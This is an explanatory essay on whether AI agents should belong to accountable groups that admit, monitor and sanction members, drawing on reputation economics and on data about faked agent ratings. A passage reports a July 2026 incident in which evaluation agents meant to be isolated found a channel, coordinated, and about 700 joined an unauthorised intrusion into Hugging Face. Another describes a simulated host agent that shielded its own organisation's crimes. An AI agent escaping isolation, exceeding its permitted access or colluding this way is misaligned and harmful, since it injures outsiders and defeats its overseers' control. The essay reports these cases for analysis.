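# Should AI agents belong to groups that answer for their conduct?

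## What would it mean for an AI agent to belong to an accountable group?

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions for someone with little step-by-step direction. It may buy goods, negotiate a price, or write and run code. Agents have begun to deal with agents that belong to strangers, which raises one of the oldest problems of commerce, how to trust a party you have no history with. One proposed remedy is modeled on merchant communities, guilds and bar associations. Each agent would belong to an accountable group, meaning a body that admits, monitors and sanctions its members and that itself loses something when they do wrong. Clients could then use what they know about the group to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar agent.

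### Hiring an unknown auditor

Suppose a small payments company has written a program that will hold its customers' money. The company wants a security audit before release and leaves the hiring to its purchasing agent. The purchasing agent finds an auditing agent that offers, at a good price, to read the code and send back a list of faults. Nobody at the company has heard of the auditor, and its name first appeared three weeks ago.

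The company can check each fault on the list, but it cannot check whether the list is complete without redoing the audit. A careless report may look the same as a careful one, and the difference may show only months later, when someone empties the accounts. Paying on delivery therefore gives little protection. Economists call this kind of service a credence good because the buyer cannot judge its quality even after buying it. The seller can do too little work, sell unnecessary work, or charge for work it never did.

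Much of the infrastructure for such a purchase already exists. In June, PYMNTS reported in *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX was opening a market where agents hire one another and settle the payments themselves. Agents post tasks and pay only when they receive results, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid in stablecoins* (2026). CertiK, an early participant, sells something close to a small audit. Its service lets an agent assess the security of a crypto wallet or token before a transaction, as The Paypers reported in *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*, and another partner supplies a way to resolve disputes. Mastercard launched a service for payments between agents the same month, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026).

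Ordinary business practice lags behind. For *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They found that few organisations deliberately connected agents to one another, and that firms kept their customer-facing agents to narrow, tightly controlled tasks.

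### Agents, operators and open populations

An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and that others can hold to account for it. The audit involves two operators, the payments company and whoever runs the auditor, and neither has to be the company that trained the underlying model. AI agents are not legal entities (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*), so the payments company can sue the auditing agent's operator, if it can find one, but not the agent itself.

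Chan and colleagues also distinguish an agent from an agent instance, which is one running copy with its own user, history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same agent can behave differently. The auditor that did good work last week may share little with today's auditor beyond the name and the model.

An open population is a set of interacting agents that anyone may join, with no single owner or gatekeeper. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. At one end, a single organisation governs every agent. In the middle, several organisations accept a shared set of rules. At the far end, nobody is in charge, no one vouches for newcomers, and distrust is the sensible default. The payments company's case falls at this far end.

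In an open population of agents, the number of names is a poor guide to how many working agents there are or how many people are behind them. ERC-8004 is a set of public blockchain registries in which anyone can list an agent. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents within about three and a half months of its launch in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. Depending on the blockchain, only 3 to 15 percent had a valid registration file with a working service behind it. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human principals, a figure that Reid and colleagues cite as evidence of fabricated identities.

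### Three grounds for trusting a stranger

The purchasing agent might first check the auditor's own record. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) treat a good record as a kind of capital because it brings in future work that misconduct would put at risk. They distinguish the level of a reputation from its maturity, which is the amount of evidence behind it. A 95 percent success rate means more after a thousand jobs than after ten. A good record deters misconduct only while its holder keeps the same name, so an operator who can drop a bad name and return under a new one has less to lose.

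Even an honest record can mislead if it combines different kinds of work into a single score. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes two hypothetical agents bidding to audit a financial program that handles $10 million. One has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 percent success rate, confirmed by automated tests. The other has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, with an 85 percent success rate on the audits, confirmed by expert review. A single score would probably favour the first agent, though the second has much better evidence of skill at auditing. The paper proposes a separate record for each kind of work, weighted by how rigorous the checks were. Newcomers would still have no record, which the paper lists as an open problem.

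A visible record does not make a seller honest in every respect. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) puts language models in the role of experts who know more than their customers. Among experts with a preference for efficiency, reputation reduced skimped work and overcharging but increased unnecessary work. An auditor concerned about its reputation might likewise pad its report.

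The second ground for trust is a platform or a state that polices everyone. Platforms can keep transaction histories, demand business credentials and exclude offenders. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) goes further and raises the possibility of outlawing transactions with unregistered agents and expelling rule-breakers from the network. This would solve the payments company's problem wherever the authority could enforce its rules. Enforcement is limited in open environments because, as Reid and colleagues note, people who host their own agents have no common body to issue them identities, and no participant can compel them to adopt one.

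Central policing also depends on the honesty of the centre. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of agents from three organisations. An honest central host kept the number of crimes at zero. When the host's own organisation cheated, the host let 71 of that organisation's crimes through. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against the organisation's agents and all 55 of the organisation's false reports against innocent agents. The simulation used one model, with a prompt that set up one main offender, so the counts are not estimates of rates on real platforms. But the host's conflict of interest is real, and a group that judges its own members has it too.

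The third ground is the group. The purchasing agent might find that an association of forty operators, who all run auditing agents, stands behind the auditor. It still knows nothing about this auditor's own conduct, but it can look up how the association's members have behaved over several years and infer how this one is likely to behave. Collective reputation means this kind of inference from a group's past conduct to a member's. Forty operators cannot abandon a shared name as easily as one operator can abandon a three-week-old name in an afternoon.

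### Five features of an accountable group

An accountable group must control who joins, set rules for conduct, monitor its members, sanction those who break the rules, and face a penalty itself when they do. A shared name alone would do little to make the group accountable.

Admission means that someone decides who may use the association's name. The association might verify the operator's legal identity, test the agent by having it audit code with known faults, and ask for a stake, which is a deposit forfeited if misconduct is proven. Its rules might require members to disclose any tie to the code's author, run certain tests, and keep logs of what they examined. Clients need to know these rules to tell whether a disappointing audit broke them.

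Monitoring is the expensive part. The association could pick one audit in twenty and have another member repeat it. A rival auditor is better placed than the client to notice that the first auditor skipped half the code, and it has a reason to check carefully if its income depends on the association's reputation.

Sanctions can range from a warning through fines and suspension to expulsion. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system in which, after a verified breach, each counterparty restricts what it will let the offending agent do, in proportion to the breach, and restores the agent's standing once the agent has made amends. The system is modeled on a hunting band in which even the lowest-status members could sanction Cephu, an accomplished hunter, until he rejoined the band. It is unknown, as the paper acknowledges, whether signs of disapproval from other agents would change an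 AI agent's later conduct. Penalties that reduce the operator's income do not depend on the agent responding to disapproval.

These four features have a long history. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed how communities sustain cooperation through rules on membership, monitoring, sanctions and conflict resolution.

The fifth feature, that the group itself loses something when a member misbehaves, gives members a reason to take the other four seriously. If the association collected fees and lost nothing when an auditor cheated, its cheapest course would be to admit everyone and investigate no one. The loss may be money, as when a common fund compensates the payments company, or standing, as when clients stop hiring from the association. Making the cheating member forfeit its stake is not enough if the other thirty-nine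 operators lose nothing.

### Neighbouring arrangements

Certification is the closest alternative to membership in an accountable group. Chan and colleagues describe it as making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent instance, such as what data it collects or which tools it can use. The payments company would want such claims. But certificate holders have no duties to one another. If one certified auditor cheats, the rest owe nothing, so holders have little reason to watch one another. A certification scheme would come close to being an accountable group if the certifier paid victims from a fund that certificate holders had to replenish.

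A ratings site collects opinions and excludes hardly anyone. The reputation registry in ERC-8004 bars an agent's controllers from rating it, but Xiong and colleagues found that someone could fabricate or destroy a reputation there for a median cost of under six cents. False ratings might eventually drive users away from such a site, but they do not make one rated agent answerable for another.

An employer is harder to distinguish from an accountable group, since a firm hires, instructs, supervises and dismisses, and it pays for its mistakes. A large firm that ran a thousand auditing agents under its own name would give the payments company much of the assurance it wants. But an employer's agents all belong to one operator, while an accountable group joins separate operators who may compete for the same work. Such a group appeals most to small operators, who could share a reputation that none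 of them could build alone. A trade lobby also joins competitors and protects their reputation, but it can spend its dues on persuading legislators and never discipline a member. Real associations often both lobby and discipline their members, which is one reason to judge them by their conduct and not by their charters.

### An untested proposal with two sides

Nobody has yet tried this whole arrangement on AI agents at scale. Its parts come from the economics of reputation, the history of guilds and merchants, the study of shared resources, and the running of internet services. Research on AI agents adds some of the infrastructure and, recently, a call to build institutions.

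In January 2025, Chan and colleagues argued for agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it deals with the world. They compare training a model to training a driver, and infrastructure to the traffic lights and speed cameras that also keep roads safe. Even good training cannot assure a counterparty that some human will answer for an illegal instruction. Infrastructure would attribute actions to agents and the people behind them, shape agents' interactions, and help to detect and undo harm.

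Their proposal for attribution, identity binding, is to verify who someone is and then link that identity to the agent or its actions. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and release it when a wronged client needs redress, and an accountable group could plausibly be that intermediary. Chan and colleagues also list drawbacks, including leaks of personal data and discouraging whistleblowers. Identity binding would let the payments company find out whom to sue, but it would not give anyone a reason to catch the bad audit before the money was gone.

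Törnberg (November 2026) argues that AI research should make institutional design a distinct focus, because agents that behave well individually do not guarantee good collective results. Since agents can be copied, replaced or reconfigured, he would hold their identifiable human or organisational operators accountable, with records of what the agents did. He also warns against assuming that principles from human institutions will work on agents, and proposes experiments to test whether they do. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that an open network of agents without common rules or a way to settle disputes is not yet a society, and that no full agent society exists so far.

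Agents can organise without anyone designing an institution for them, and their sophisticated cooperation can harm outsiders. Törnberg opens with an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and developed conventions. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

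The auditors' association poses the same danger. If it earns clients' trust, they may refuse to hire anyone else, and then only members could make a living from audits. Members who meet to compare one another's work can also compare prices. They might make the trial audit so hard, or the stake so large, that a capable newcomer with a cheaper service never gets in. Törnberg names both collusion and barriers to entry as risks of rules that tie benefits to contributions. The case for accountable groups therefore depends on how much misconduct they would prevent that individual records and central policing would miss, and on how much clients and excluded competitors would lose.

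## Why is a separate reputation for each agent not enough?

An agent's own record keeps its operator honest because cheating puts future income at risk. When that income is worth more than what the operator could gain by cheating today, the operator earns more by being honest, even if no court gets involved.

An operator loses less from a bad reputation if it can switch to a new name. After such an identity reset, it loses only the difference between what it would have earned under the old name and what it will earn under the new one. An operator can also mount a Sybil attack by running many names at once and passing them off as independent parties. If it ruins one name by stealing, it can continue under another. It can also use the names to post praise for one another and criticism of competitors until the ratings are nearly useless.

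### Newcomers pay for other people's cheating

People were escaping bad reputations by changing names before AI agents existed. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. After the members found her out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and when that group banished her, she joined another. Cases like this make people suspicious of every newcomer, and Friedman and Resnick asked whether a community could avoid this suspicion.

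In their model, players pair off at random in each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the full history of every name. At the end of each round, some players leave for good and new ones replace them.

When players can't change their names, almost everyone cooperates. Players treat newcomers well and punish anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable. This rule fails if players can freely take new names, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and be treated well again.

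Under a harsher rule, everyone would permanently stop cooperating after a single act of cheating. In theory this deters everyone, but one malicious player or one accidental mistake would end all cooperation. Under a gentler rule, players would distrust newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated. In a large population, somebody cheats or makes a mistake in nearly every round, so newcomers would still face distrust nearly all the time.

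In the arrangement that survives, veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it and later become veterans themselves. Anyone who drops a name starts again as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. In their proof, a veteran's position must be worth enough more than a newcomer's to outweigh the gain from cheating once, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to veterans. A trial period of low-value trade would lose that value instead.

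In the game itself, the average payoff falls only slightly, from 1 to about 0.95, if a tenth of the players leave each round. But the dues have to match what a player could gain by cheating, which in this game is only 1 extra. An auditor who could help to empty a client's accounts could gain much more, so honest new auditors would have to accept much heavier dues.

New sellers on eBay may have to pay their dues by accepting lower prices. When people traded cards for the game *Magic* online, a trader without a reputation had to mail a card first and hope the veteran would send one back. A new auditing agent might have to work for months at low rates on minor jobs. An honest newcomer doesn't deserve this treatment, but clients can't tell it apart from a cheat using a new name.

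### The temptation grows with the reputation

Friedman and Resnick's players face the same temptation in every round. In most markets, the temptation grows with success because clients entrust more money to an agent with a good reputation. Gatta and colleagues build their model around this effect. Demand rises with both the level of a reputation and its maturity, or depth of evidence, each measured from 0 to 1. In their numerical runs, demand is the square root of the product of level and maturity. An agent with a level and maturity of 0.9 handles a volume of 0.9, while one with the same level but a maturity of 0.1 handles only 0.3.

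In each period, the agent can either work honestly or cheat. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on the volume it handles and decides how much to spend on quality, which affects its later ratings. If it cheats, it keeps part of what clients entrusted to it, pays the cost of re-entry, and starts again with almost no reputation. The baseline fee is 6 percent of volume and a cheating agent can keep 70 percent, so one theft at full reputation brings in almost as much as twelve periods of fees.

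The agent picks the option with the higher total value, counting later income at a discount. With a discount factor of 0.95, income one period away counts for 95 percent of the same income today. A better reputation raises the value of both options, since the agent has more future business to lose and access to more of other people's money.

A better reputation can make cheating more or less tempting, depending on the numbers. Gatta and colleagues derive a simple condition for the limiting case in which reputations change very slowly and the agent posts no stake. The temptation to cheat rises with reputation if the share that a cheat can keep exceeds the fee divided by one minus the discount factor. With the baseline fee of 0.06 and a share of 0.7, a discount factor of 0.95 gives a threshold of 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2, so a better reputation makes cheating less tempting. At a discount factor of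 0.9, the threshold is 0.6, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. Even then, an agent may prefer honesty at every level of reputation, because the condition concerns only whether the temptation rises or falls.

The discount factor is closer to 1 when clients arrive often, so an agent that does thousands of small jobs a week has more to lose from a bad reputation than one that does a few large audits a year. But clients need protection most in the large audits.

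In the model, making a cheat start over under a new name generally deters cheating more than lowering its score under the old one, because a cheat that keeps its name also keeps its long track record and some of the demand that comes with it. A marketplace that only lowers an offender's score may therefore be more lenient than one that closes the account, even though a new account is easy to open.

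### What a reset costs

In an example much simpler than the full model, an established auditing agent earns 10 a period, while a fresh identity earns 2 a period for five periods and 10 after that. The discount factor is 0.95. An operator who cheats and starts again with a fresh identity loses 8 in each of the next five periods, for a discounted loss of 8 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵), or about 34.4. The operator also gives up the 10 it would have earned honestly in the period of the theft, so a theft is profitable if it brings in more than about 44.4. The operator can then rebuild its reputation and steal again.

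The loss depends heavily on what the operator can return to:

| After the theft | Present value of lost income |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever hires the operator again | 190 |
| It starts a fresh identity | 34.4 |
| It switches to a spare with three of the five lean periods behind it | 14.8 |
| It switches to a spare that is fully aged | 0 |

If the operator has a fully aged spare name, the record no longer deters theft, and any theft that brings in more than one period's honest pay is worthwhile. This assumes the spare was idle. If it already earned 10 a period from its own clients, the operator would lose the first name's income and have to build another name. Idle spares make most sense when a second name would mainly take work from the first, and when the operator can age it with invented jobs and ratings at almost no cost.

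Clients could respond by requiring more lean periods. Ten would raise the cost of a reset to about 61, but every honest newcomer would also have to get through all ten, as in Friedman and Resnick's result.

### Half a million ratings

Public data give some idea of how easily an operator can manufacture a record. The ERC-8004 blockchain registries held 530,266 identity registrations and 505,567 feedback entries by 1 September 2026, according to an updated survey by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Web3 × AI Agents*. The feedback came from 21,872 addresses, an average of 23 entries each. On the blockchain BNB Chain, 108 addresses wrote 29,626 entries, and on Gnosis a single address wrote all the feedback. An earlier snapshot of Ethereum alone, *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), contained 980 entries from 197 addresses, or about five each.

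The agent registrations also look odd. On some blockchains, thousands of addresses registered little more than one agent each, which Shen and colleagues consider consistent with people creating wallets to collect free tokens. A limit on registrations per address would not prevent this. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each, and requiring proof that each registrant is a real person would not prevent that.

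Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil attacks in the data up to 13 May. They traced each reviewer's wallet to whoever first funded it, and flagged reviewers who shared a funder. They flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Chain and 90.6 percent on Base. Shared funding is circumstantial evidence, since two strangers might have bought their first coins through the same exchange. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent leaving the same scores and tags, which is harder to explain as coincidence. Without the flagged feedback, 86.8 percent of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings left.

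Almost none of the feedback came with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7 percent of entries contained neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. The registry's built-in score is a plain average of ratings that can be practically any size, so a single entry can outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 entries averaging 99.9, and one more entry of about minus 155,000 would have brought its score to zero.

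A client would be foolish to hire an auditor based on such ratings. But the ratings are weaker evidence against individual reputation in general, because the registry's designers left it to outside services to filter reviewers, and those services did not yet exist. Little money was at stake either, so few honest clients had any reason to write a careful review. On Base, the median agent whose payments Xiong and colleagues could attribute had received about 70 cents.

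Better design would help. Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, requiring proof of a real transaction, making influential ratings expensive, and capping the influence of each person instead of each address. But an operator with several wallets can produce proof of a transaction by paying itself. Shen and colleagues found something similar in the records of x402, a protocol for payments between programs. On one day in December 2025, $9,997 passed from wallet to wallet, halving at each step, and at least 42 percent of that day's recorded volume was the same money counted repeatedly. A cap per person would be harder to evade, but someone would have to identify the people behind the addresses.

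### Could stakes, verified operators or escrow do the job?

Critics of accountable groups can accept all this and still reply that a few supports would make individual reputation sufficient without groups. An operator could post a stake, prove who it is, or leave its payment with a third party until the work passes inspection. These measures act on the operator directly and don't require competitors to organise, which would create a risk of collusion.

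In the example, suppose an auditor could gain 100 by cheating, net of its honest pay. The reset costs it 34.4, so a stake of about 66 would remove the profit. If the operator had an aged spare, it would avoid the reset cost, and the stake would have to be 100. In Gatta and colleagues' simulations with a discount factor of 0.9 and slow-moving reputations, raising the stake in steps to 30 percent of volume eventually made cheating unprofitable at every level of reputation.

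Honest agents also pay for this protection, because money held as a stake cannot earn anything elsewhere. In the same simulations, a stake of 30 percent costs an honest agent 15 percent of its fee income. Gatta and colleagues also show that an honest agent's best response to a larger stake is, if anything, to spend less on quality, because the larger stake makes each extra client worth less to it. They advise setting the stake as low as deterrence allows and paying interest on it to reduce the burden. Chishti and colleagues would require a larger stake from an agent with few rigorously checked audits than from one with many. This makes sense for the client, but it raises the dues for newcomers, who have few audits.

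An entry fee is simpler than a stake because nobody has to prove misconduct, but it works less well when people differ in wealth. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which rich players feel the loss of a given sum only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. A fee that deterred the rich from cheating would have to exceed 100, but a lifetime of cooperation is worth 10 to a poor player, so the poor would stay out. Among AI agents, a fee that a large company would barely notice could keep a lone developer from entering.

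Verified operators are the most promising of the alternatives. Friedman and Resnick proposed that an intermediary issue each person one permanent pseudonym for each field of activity. They compare the method to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter inside, which the intermediary never reads. The holder then has a certified pseudonym that nobody, including the intermediary, can trace to a real name. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players who accept such a pseudonym cooperate almost fully, and newcomers don't have to put up with poor treatment while they build a reputation.

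The scheme depends on people not lending their identities to one another, and on a sound way to tie agents to legal persons. Tying them raises other difficulties. Where the scheme works, it removes much of the case for groups, because a verified auditor that cheats cannot come back under another name. The loss in the example then rises from 34.4 back to 190.

Escrow suits work that someone can check on delivery. Under ERC-8183, a draft standard that Gatta and colleagues describe, the client deposits the payment, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the money or refund it. For a translation or a piece of code with tests, this may be all the protection a client needs. It protects the client much less in the security audit, where a missed fault may surface long after delivery. Holding the fee for a year would help, but small operators would have to wait a year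 to be paid. Even then, the fee may be tiny compared with what the client stands to lose.

All of these remedies work only if someone notices the misconduct. Gatta and colleagues assume that cheating damages the agent's reputation immediately, which is reasonable for an agent that runs off with the money, but a careless audit can go unnoticed. Suppose that only one in four bad audits is ever discovered, and that cheating is still worth 100. The operator then expects to lose only a quarter of its stake and a quarter of the 34.4, so the stake needed to deter it rises from about 66 to about 366. If tying up money costs 1 percent a period, that stake costs more than a third of an established auditor's income of 10, and more than a newcomer earns. Verification has the same limit, because a fault that nobody finds doesn't damage a permanent name.

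Raising the chance of detection from one in four to one in two would cut the necessary stake to about 166. A group might raise that chance, because its members know the work and would lose from one another's failures. But a client could also hire a second auditor, and an insurer could send inspectors, so to add anything, a group would have to find bad work more reliably or more cheaply than they do. It would also need a name that is hard to replace, because an operator who can register forty agents in an afternoon can register an association of them just as quickly.

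## When does a shared reputation make members behave better, and when worse?

A group's good reputation gives each member something to lose. But members of a distrusted group gain little by behaving well, and one careless member of a very large group hardly affects its reputation. Economists have modelled all of these effects and reach different conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about what clients and fellow members can find out.

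### The same members, trusted or distrusted

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) gave the first formal account of how individual and group reputations affect each other. He argued that collective reputation matters only when clients can see some but not all of each member's past. Members would have no personal record to protect if clients saw none of it, and clients could ignore the group if they saw all of it.

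His main example was corruption among officials, but the model also fits an association of auditors. Honest auditors never cheat, dishonest ones always do, and opportunists cheat whenever they gain from it. In each period, every auditor meets a new client, who offers either an important job or a minor one. The client would like to offer the important job, but a cheat can do much more damage in that job. After each period some auditors leave, and newcomers with the same mix of types replace them.

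The client does not know the auditor's type or how long it has been in business, but it can look at the auditor's record. A bad record proves that the auditor has cheated before, but a clean one may mean only that nobody told this client about past cheating.

Suppose 20 percent of auditors are honest, 10 percent are dishonest and 70 percent are opportunists. An auditor stays for another period with probability 0.9. If it has ever cheated, each new client has a 50 percent chance of finding out. Cheating brings in an extra 0.2 a period, and an important job is worth 1 more to the auditor than a minor one. Clients offer important jobs only to auditors they think are at least 75 percent likely to work honestly. The discount factor is 0.63, which allows for the chance that the auditor leaves before the next period.

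If the opportunists work honestly, only the 10 dishonest auditors in every 100 cheat. One of the 10 is a newcomer that has not cheated yet, and half of the other nine escape notice, so on average 5.5 of them have clean records, as do the other 90 auditors. An auditor with a clean record therefore has a 90 / 95.5, or 94 percent, chance of working honestly, and clients offer important jobs to anyone with a clean record. An opportunist who began to cheat would gain 0.2 in every period, which is worth 0.54 today. But it would lose 0.85 by missing the important job half the time from the next period on, so it does better to stay honest.

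If the opportunists cheat, 80 of every 100 auditors are cheats, and 44 of those have clean records. Only 20 auditors are honest, so an auditor with a clean record has a 20 / 64, or 31 percent, chance of being honest. Clients therefore offer everyone minor jobs. Opportunists then have no trust to lose, so they have reason to cheat for the extra 0.2. Their cheating justifies the clients' suspicion, although the auditors are no different from the ones clients trusted before.

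Better information helps sustain the good outcome. If clients had less than about a 32 percent chance of learning that an auditor had cheated, opportunists would cheat even while clients trusted them. Better information is less effective at preventing the bad outcome. Even if every client learned of all past cheating, an auditor with a clean record in the bad outcome would have only a 71 percent chance of being honest, because newcomers who haven't cheated yet look the same as honest veterans. With other numbers, very good information can rule out the bad outcome.

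### How a scandal outlives the people who caused it

Tirole then asked what would happen if a trusted group had one bad period, in which cheating became so profitable that every opportunist did it, before conditions returned to normal. The opportunists who took part will keep cheating. Each future client already has a 50 percent chance of learning about their past, and in this version of the model further cheating doesn't raise that chance, so it does no more harm to their reputations.

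Newcomers start with no misconduct behind them, but even if every opportunistic newcomer worked honestly, they would take a long time to restore the group's reputation as the old members leave. A member with a clean record would have only a 42 percent chance of working honestly in the period after the scandal, 61 percent in period 4 and 74 percent in period 8. The chance would not pass the 75 percent that clients require until period 9.

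An opportunist who joins in period 1 therefore faces eight periods of distrust, however well it behaves. Cheating throughout gains it about 0.53 in today's terms. The trust it puts at risk would begin in period 9 at the earliest and is worth at most about 0.03 today, so it cheats. Every opportunist who joins later finds that all the opportunists before it have cheated, and faces the same choice with the same numbers. The group never recovers, even long after the last participant in the scandal has left.

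Short crackdowns fail for the same reason. Tirole shows that a single period of tough enforcement can stop cheating for that period and change nothing afterwards. With the numbers above, even five periods in which no opportunist cheated would not be enough. Auditors would still face three more periods of distrust when the crackdown ended, so they would find it worthwhile to cheat.

The trap depends on clients not knowing when an auditor joined. If the association published joining dates, clients could judge newcomers separately. Ninety percent of newcomers would work honestly if trusted, well above the 75 percent that clients require, so trust could begin again with the first group to join after the scandal. But it might not, because clients who expected the new opportunists to cheat would again be proved right. An association of AI agents could easily publish joining dates, but the dates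 would be of little use unless it also prevented agents from resetting their identities.

### Shunned by clients or expelled by the group

So far, clients have punished cheats themselves by refusing them important jobs, which Tirole calls direct exclusion. This works only if clients can learn something about the particular member they deal with. A car buyer doesn't know who fitted the brakes and can react only to the maker's name. The worker has reason to be careful because the firm might dismiss him. This is delegated exclusion, in which buyers judge the group as a whole and leave it to judge its members.

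In this version, the firm is a workers' cooperative that shares its income among its members. Buyers pay according to the average quality they expect, and the firm dismisses any worker it finds has done bad work. Suppose a good product is worth 1 to buyers and a bad one is worth nothing. Good work takes an opportunist effort worth 0.3 a period, and the firm has a 50 percent chance in each later period of discovering a worker who has shirked. With the other numbers as before, the firm can again settle into either of two conditions.

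| | Well-regarded firm | Poorly regarded firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Value to an opportunist of always doing good work | 1.84 | 0.75 |
| Value of shirking until dismissed | 1.43 | 0.85 |

Both firms are equally strict and equally likely to catch a shirker, but a job in the poorly regarded firm pays so little that an opportunist would rather shirk and risk losing it. The threat of expulsion therefore deters members least in the groups that need it most. An association of auditors could copy every rule of a successful rival and still fail to discipline its members if clients paid them no more than auditors outside the association.

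A firm that has lost its good reputation can dismiss everyone, including the honest workers, and start again. Tirole thinks this drastic step may be its only chance of recovering, if it can afford it. Replacing people is slow and expensive. An operator can replace its AI agents much more cheaply, but clients would have no reason to trust the new agents more if it ran them in the same way.

### Good names survive bad times

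In Tirole's model, only expectations separate the good outcome from the bad one, which suggests that a group could change suddenly if everyone's expectations changed together. Levin (2009), in *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, doubted that real groups behave like this. In his model, the burden of effort drifts up and down at random, and workers with bad records can earn good ones again.

When the cost of effort is very high, nobody works hard, whatever others do, and when it is very low, every capable worker does. These extremes limit how optimistic or pessimistic workers can reasonably be when the cost is in between. Levin proved that, under some further assumptions, only one pattern of behaviour is possible. Workers make an effort when its cost is below a threshold, which is higher when the group's current reputation is better.

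A respected group can keep working well in conditions where a distrusted group would give up, and a distrusted group may need a very large fall in costs before its members start to try. In Levin's example, a malpractice suit ruins a doctor's name if patients believe that only the most careless doctors get sued, so doctors take care to avoid one. Doctors have less reason to be careful if patients think that lawsuits happen to everybody, because a lawsuit then does less harm.

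He also connects the model to theories of statistical discrimination, in which employers who expect little skill from a racial or ethnic group give its members little reason to acquire any. Discrimination can persist in his model even after training becomes cheaper. For the same reason, better tools for auditing code might make a respected association more thorough but leave a distrusted one as careless as before.

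The result depends on assumptions that may not hold. For example, it assumes that employers pay a flat minimum to anyone with a bad record, and that workers don't work less hard when their group's reputation improves.

### Free riding in a large group

Winfree and McCluskey, in *Collective Reputation and Quality* (2005), expect firms to coast on a shared reputation when buyers cannot trace a product to its maker. They treat that reputation as a common resource, like a fishery. A firm draws on it by selling poor goods at the price that other firms' good work has earned.

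The size of the group matters because the members share the benefit of each auditor's care. Suppose that doing an audit carefully costs the auditor 3 and improves the association's name enough to raise its members' income by 20 in total, split equally. In an association of five, the careful auditor's share is 4, so the effort pays. In an association of ten, its share is only 2, so it does better to be careless, even though careful work would still benefit the members as a whole by 17. With these figures, care stops paying for the individual auditor once the association has more than six members.

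In Winfree and McCluskey's full model, a number of identical firms, N, share a reputation that moves gradually towards the average quality of what they sell. The firms settle at the quality where

p′ = (1 + rN/s) × c′

Here p′ is how much a slightly better reputation adds to the price, c′ is how much slightly better quality adds to a firm's cost, r is the rate at which firms discount the future, and s is how quickly buyers learn about quality. If r is 0.05 and s is 0.5, a lone firm keeps improving until a further improvement would raise the price by only 1.1 times what it adds to cost. Firms in a group of forty stop when a further improvement would still raise the price by five times what it adds to cost.

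The formula also shows that group size matters less when firms are patient or buyers learn fast. This is partly because Winfree and McCluskey assume that other firms raise their quality as the shared reputation improves, so a patient firm gains more from its effort than its immediate share. Buyers of security audits learn slowly, because missed faults surface late.

Their case study is the Washington apple. Buyers can learn only where the fruit grew from the "Washington Apple" sticker, and the official grades are based on colour, shape and size, not taste. An earlier study they cite found that the name still raised the price of the state's apples in the late 1990s, but that its reputation was declining. The growers knew that old fruit was part of the problem, since apples kept for more than nine months can lose their crispness. The industry persuaded the state legislature to ban most sales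 of the previous year's crop as fresh fruit after 1 October. A packing company sued, and in September 2002 a judge ruled in its favour. The company gained more from selling the apples than it would have from a ban that helped the industry as a whole.

Winfree and McCluskey recommend minimum quality standards, which in their model make every firm better off. They also consider having firms threaten to lower their own quality for a while if the group's reputation slips. This is like the threat of a price war in a cartel, and it is similarly hard to organise among many firms. Carrying it out is more destructive than a price war, because prices can recover at once but a damaged reputation takes time to recover.

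All of this assumes that buyers cannot tell one member's work from another's. An auditors' association could remove much of the problem by putting each auditor's name on its reports. A careless auditor would then lose some of its own business, and the other members would lose a fraction of theirs. Clients would again rely on Tirole's direct exclusion, which depends on how often they learn of bad work.

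### A small firm may have too little history to protect

Sharing a name also has an advantage that grows with the size of the group. *The Economics of Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2011) points out that a small firm may sell too little for buyers to learn much about it. If buyers will hardly notice good work, the firm has little reason to pay for it. When several small firms share a name, buyers have more results to judge by, so a good record is more convincing and worth more.

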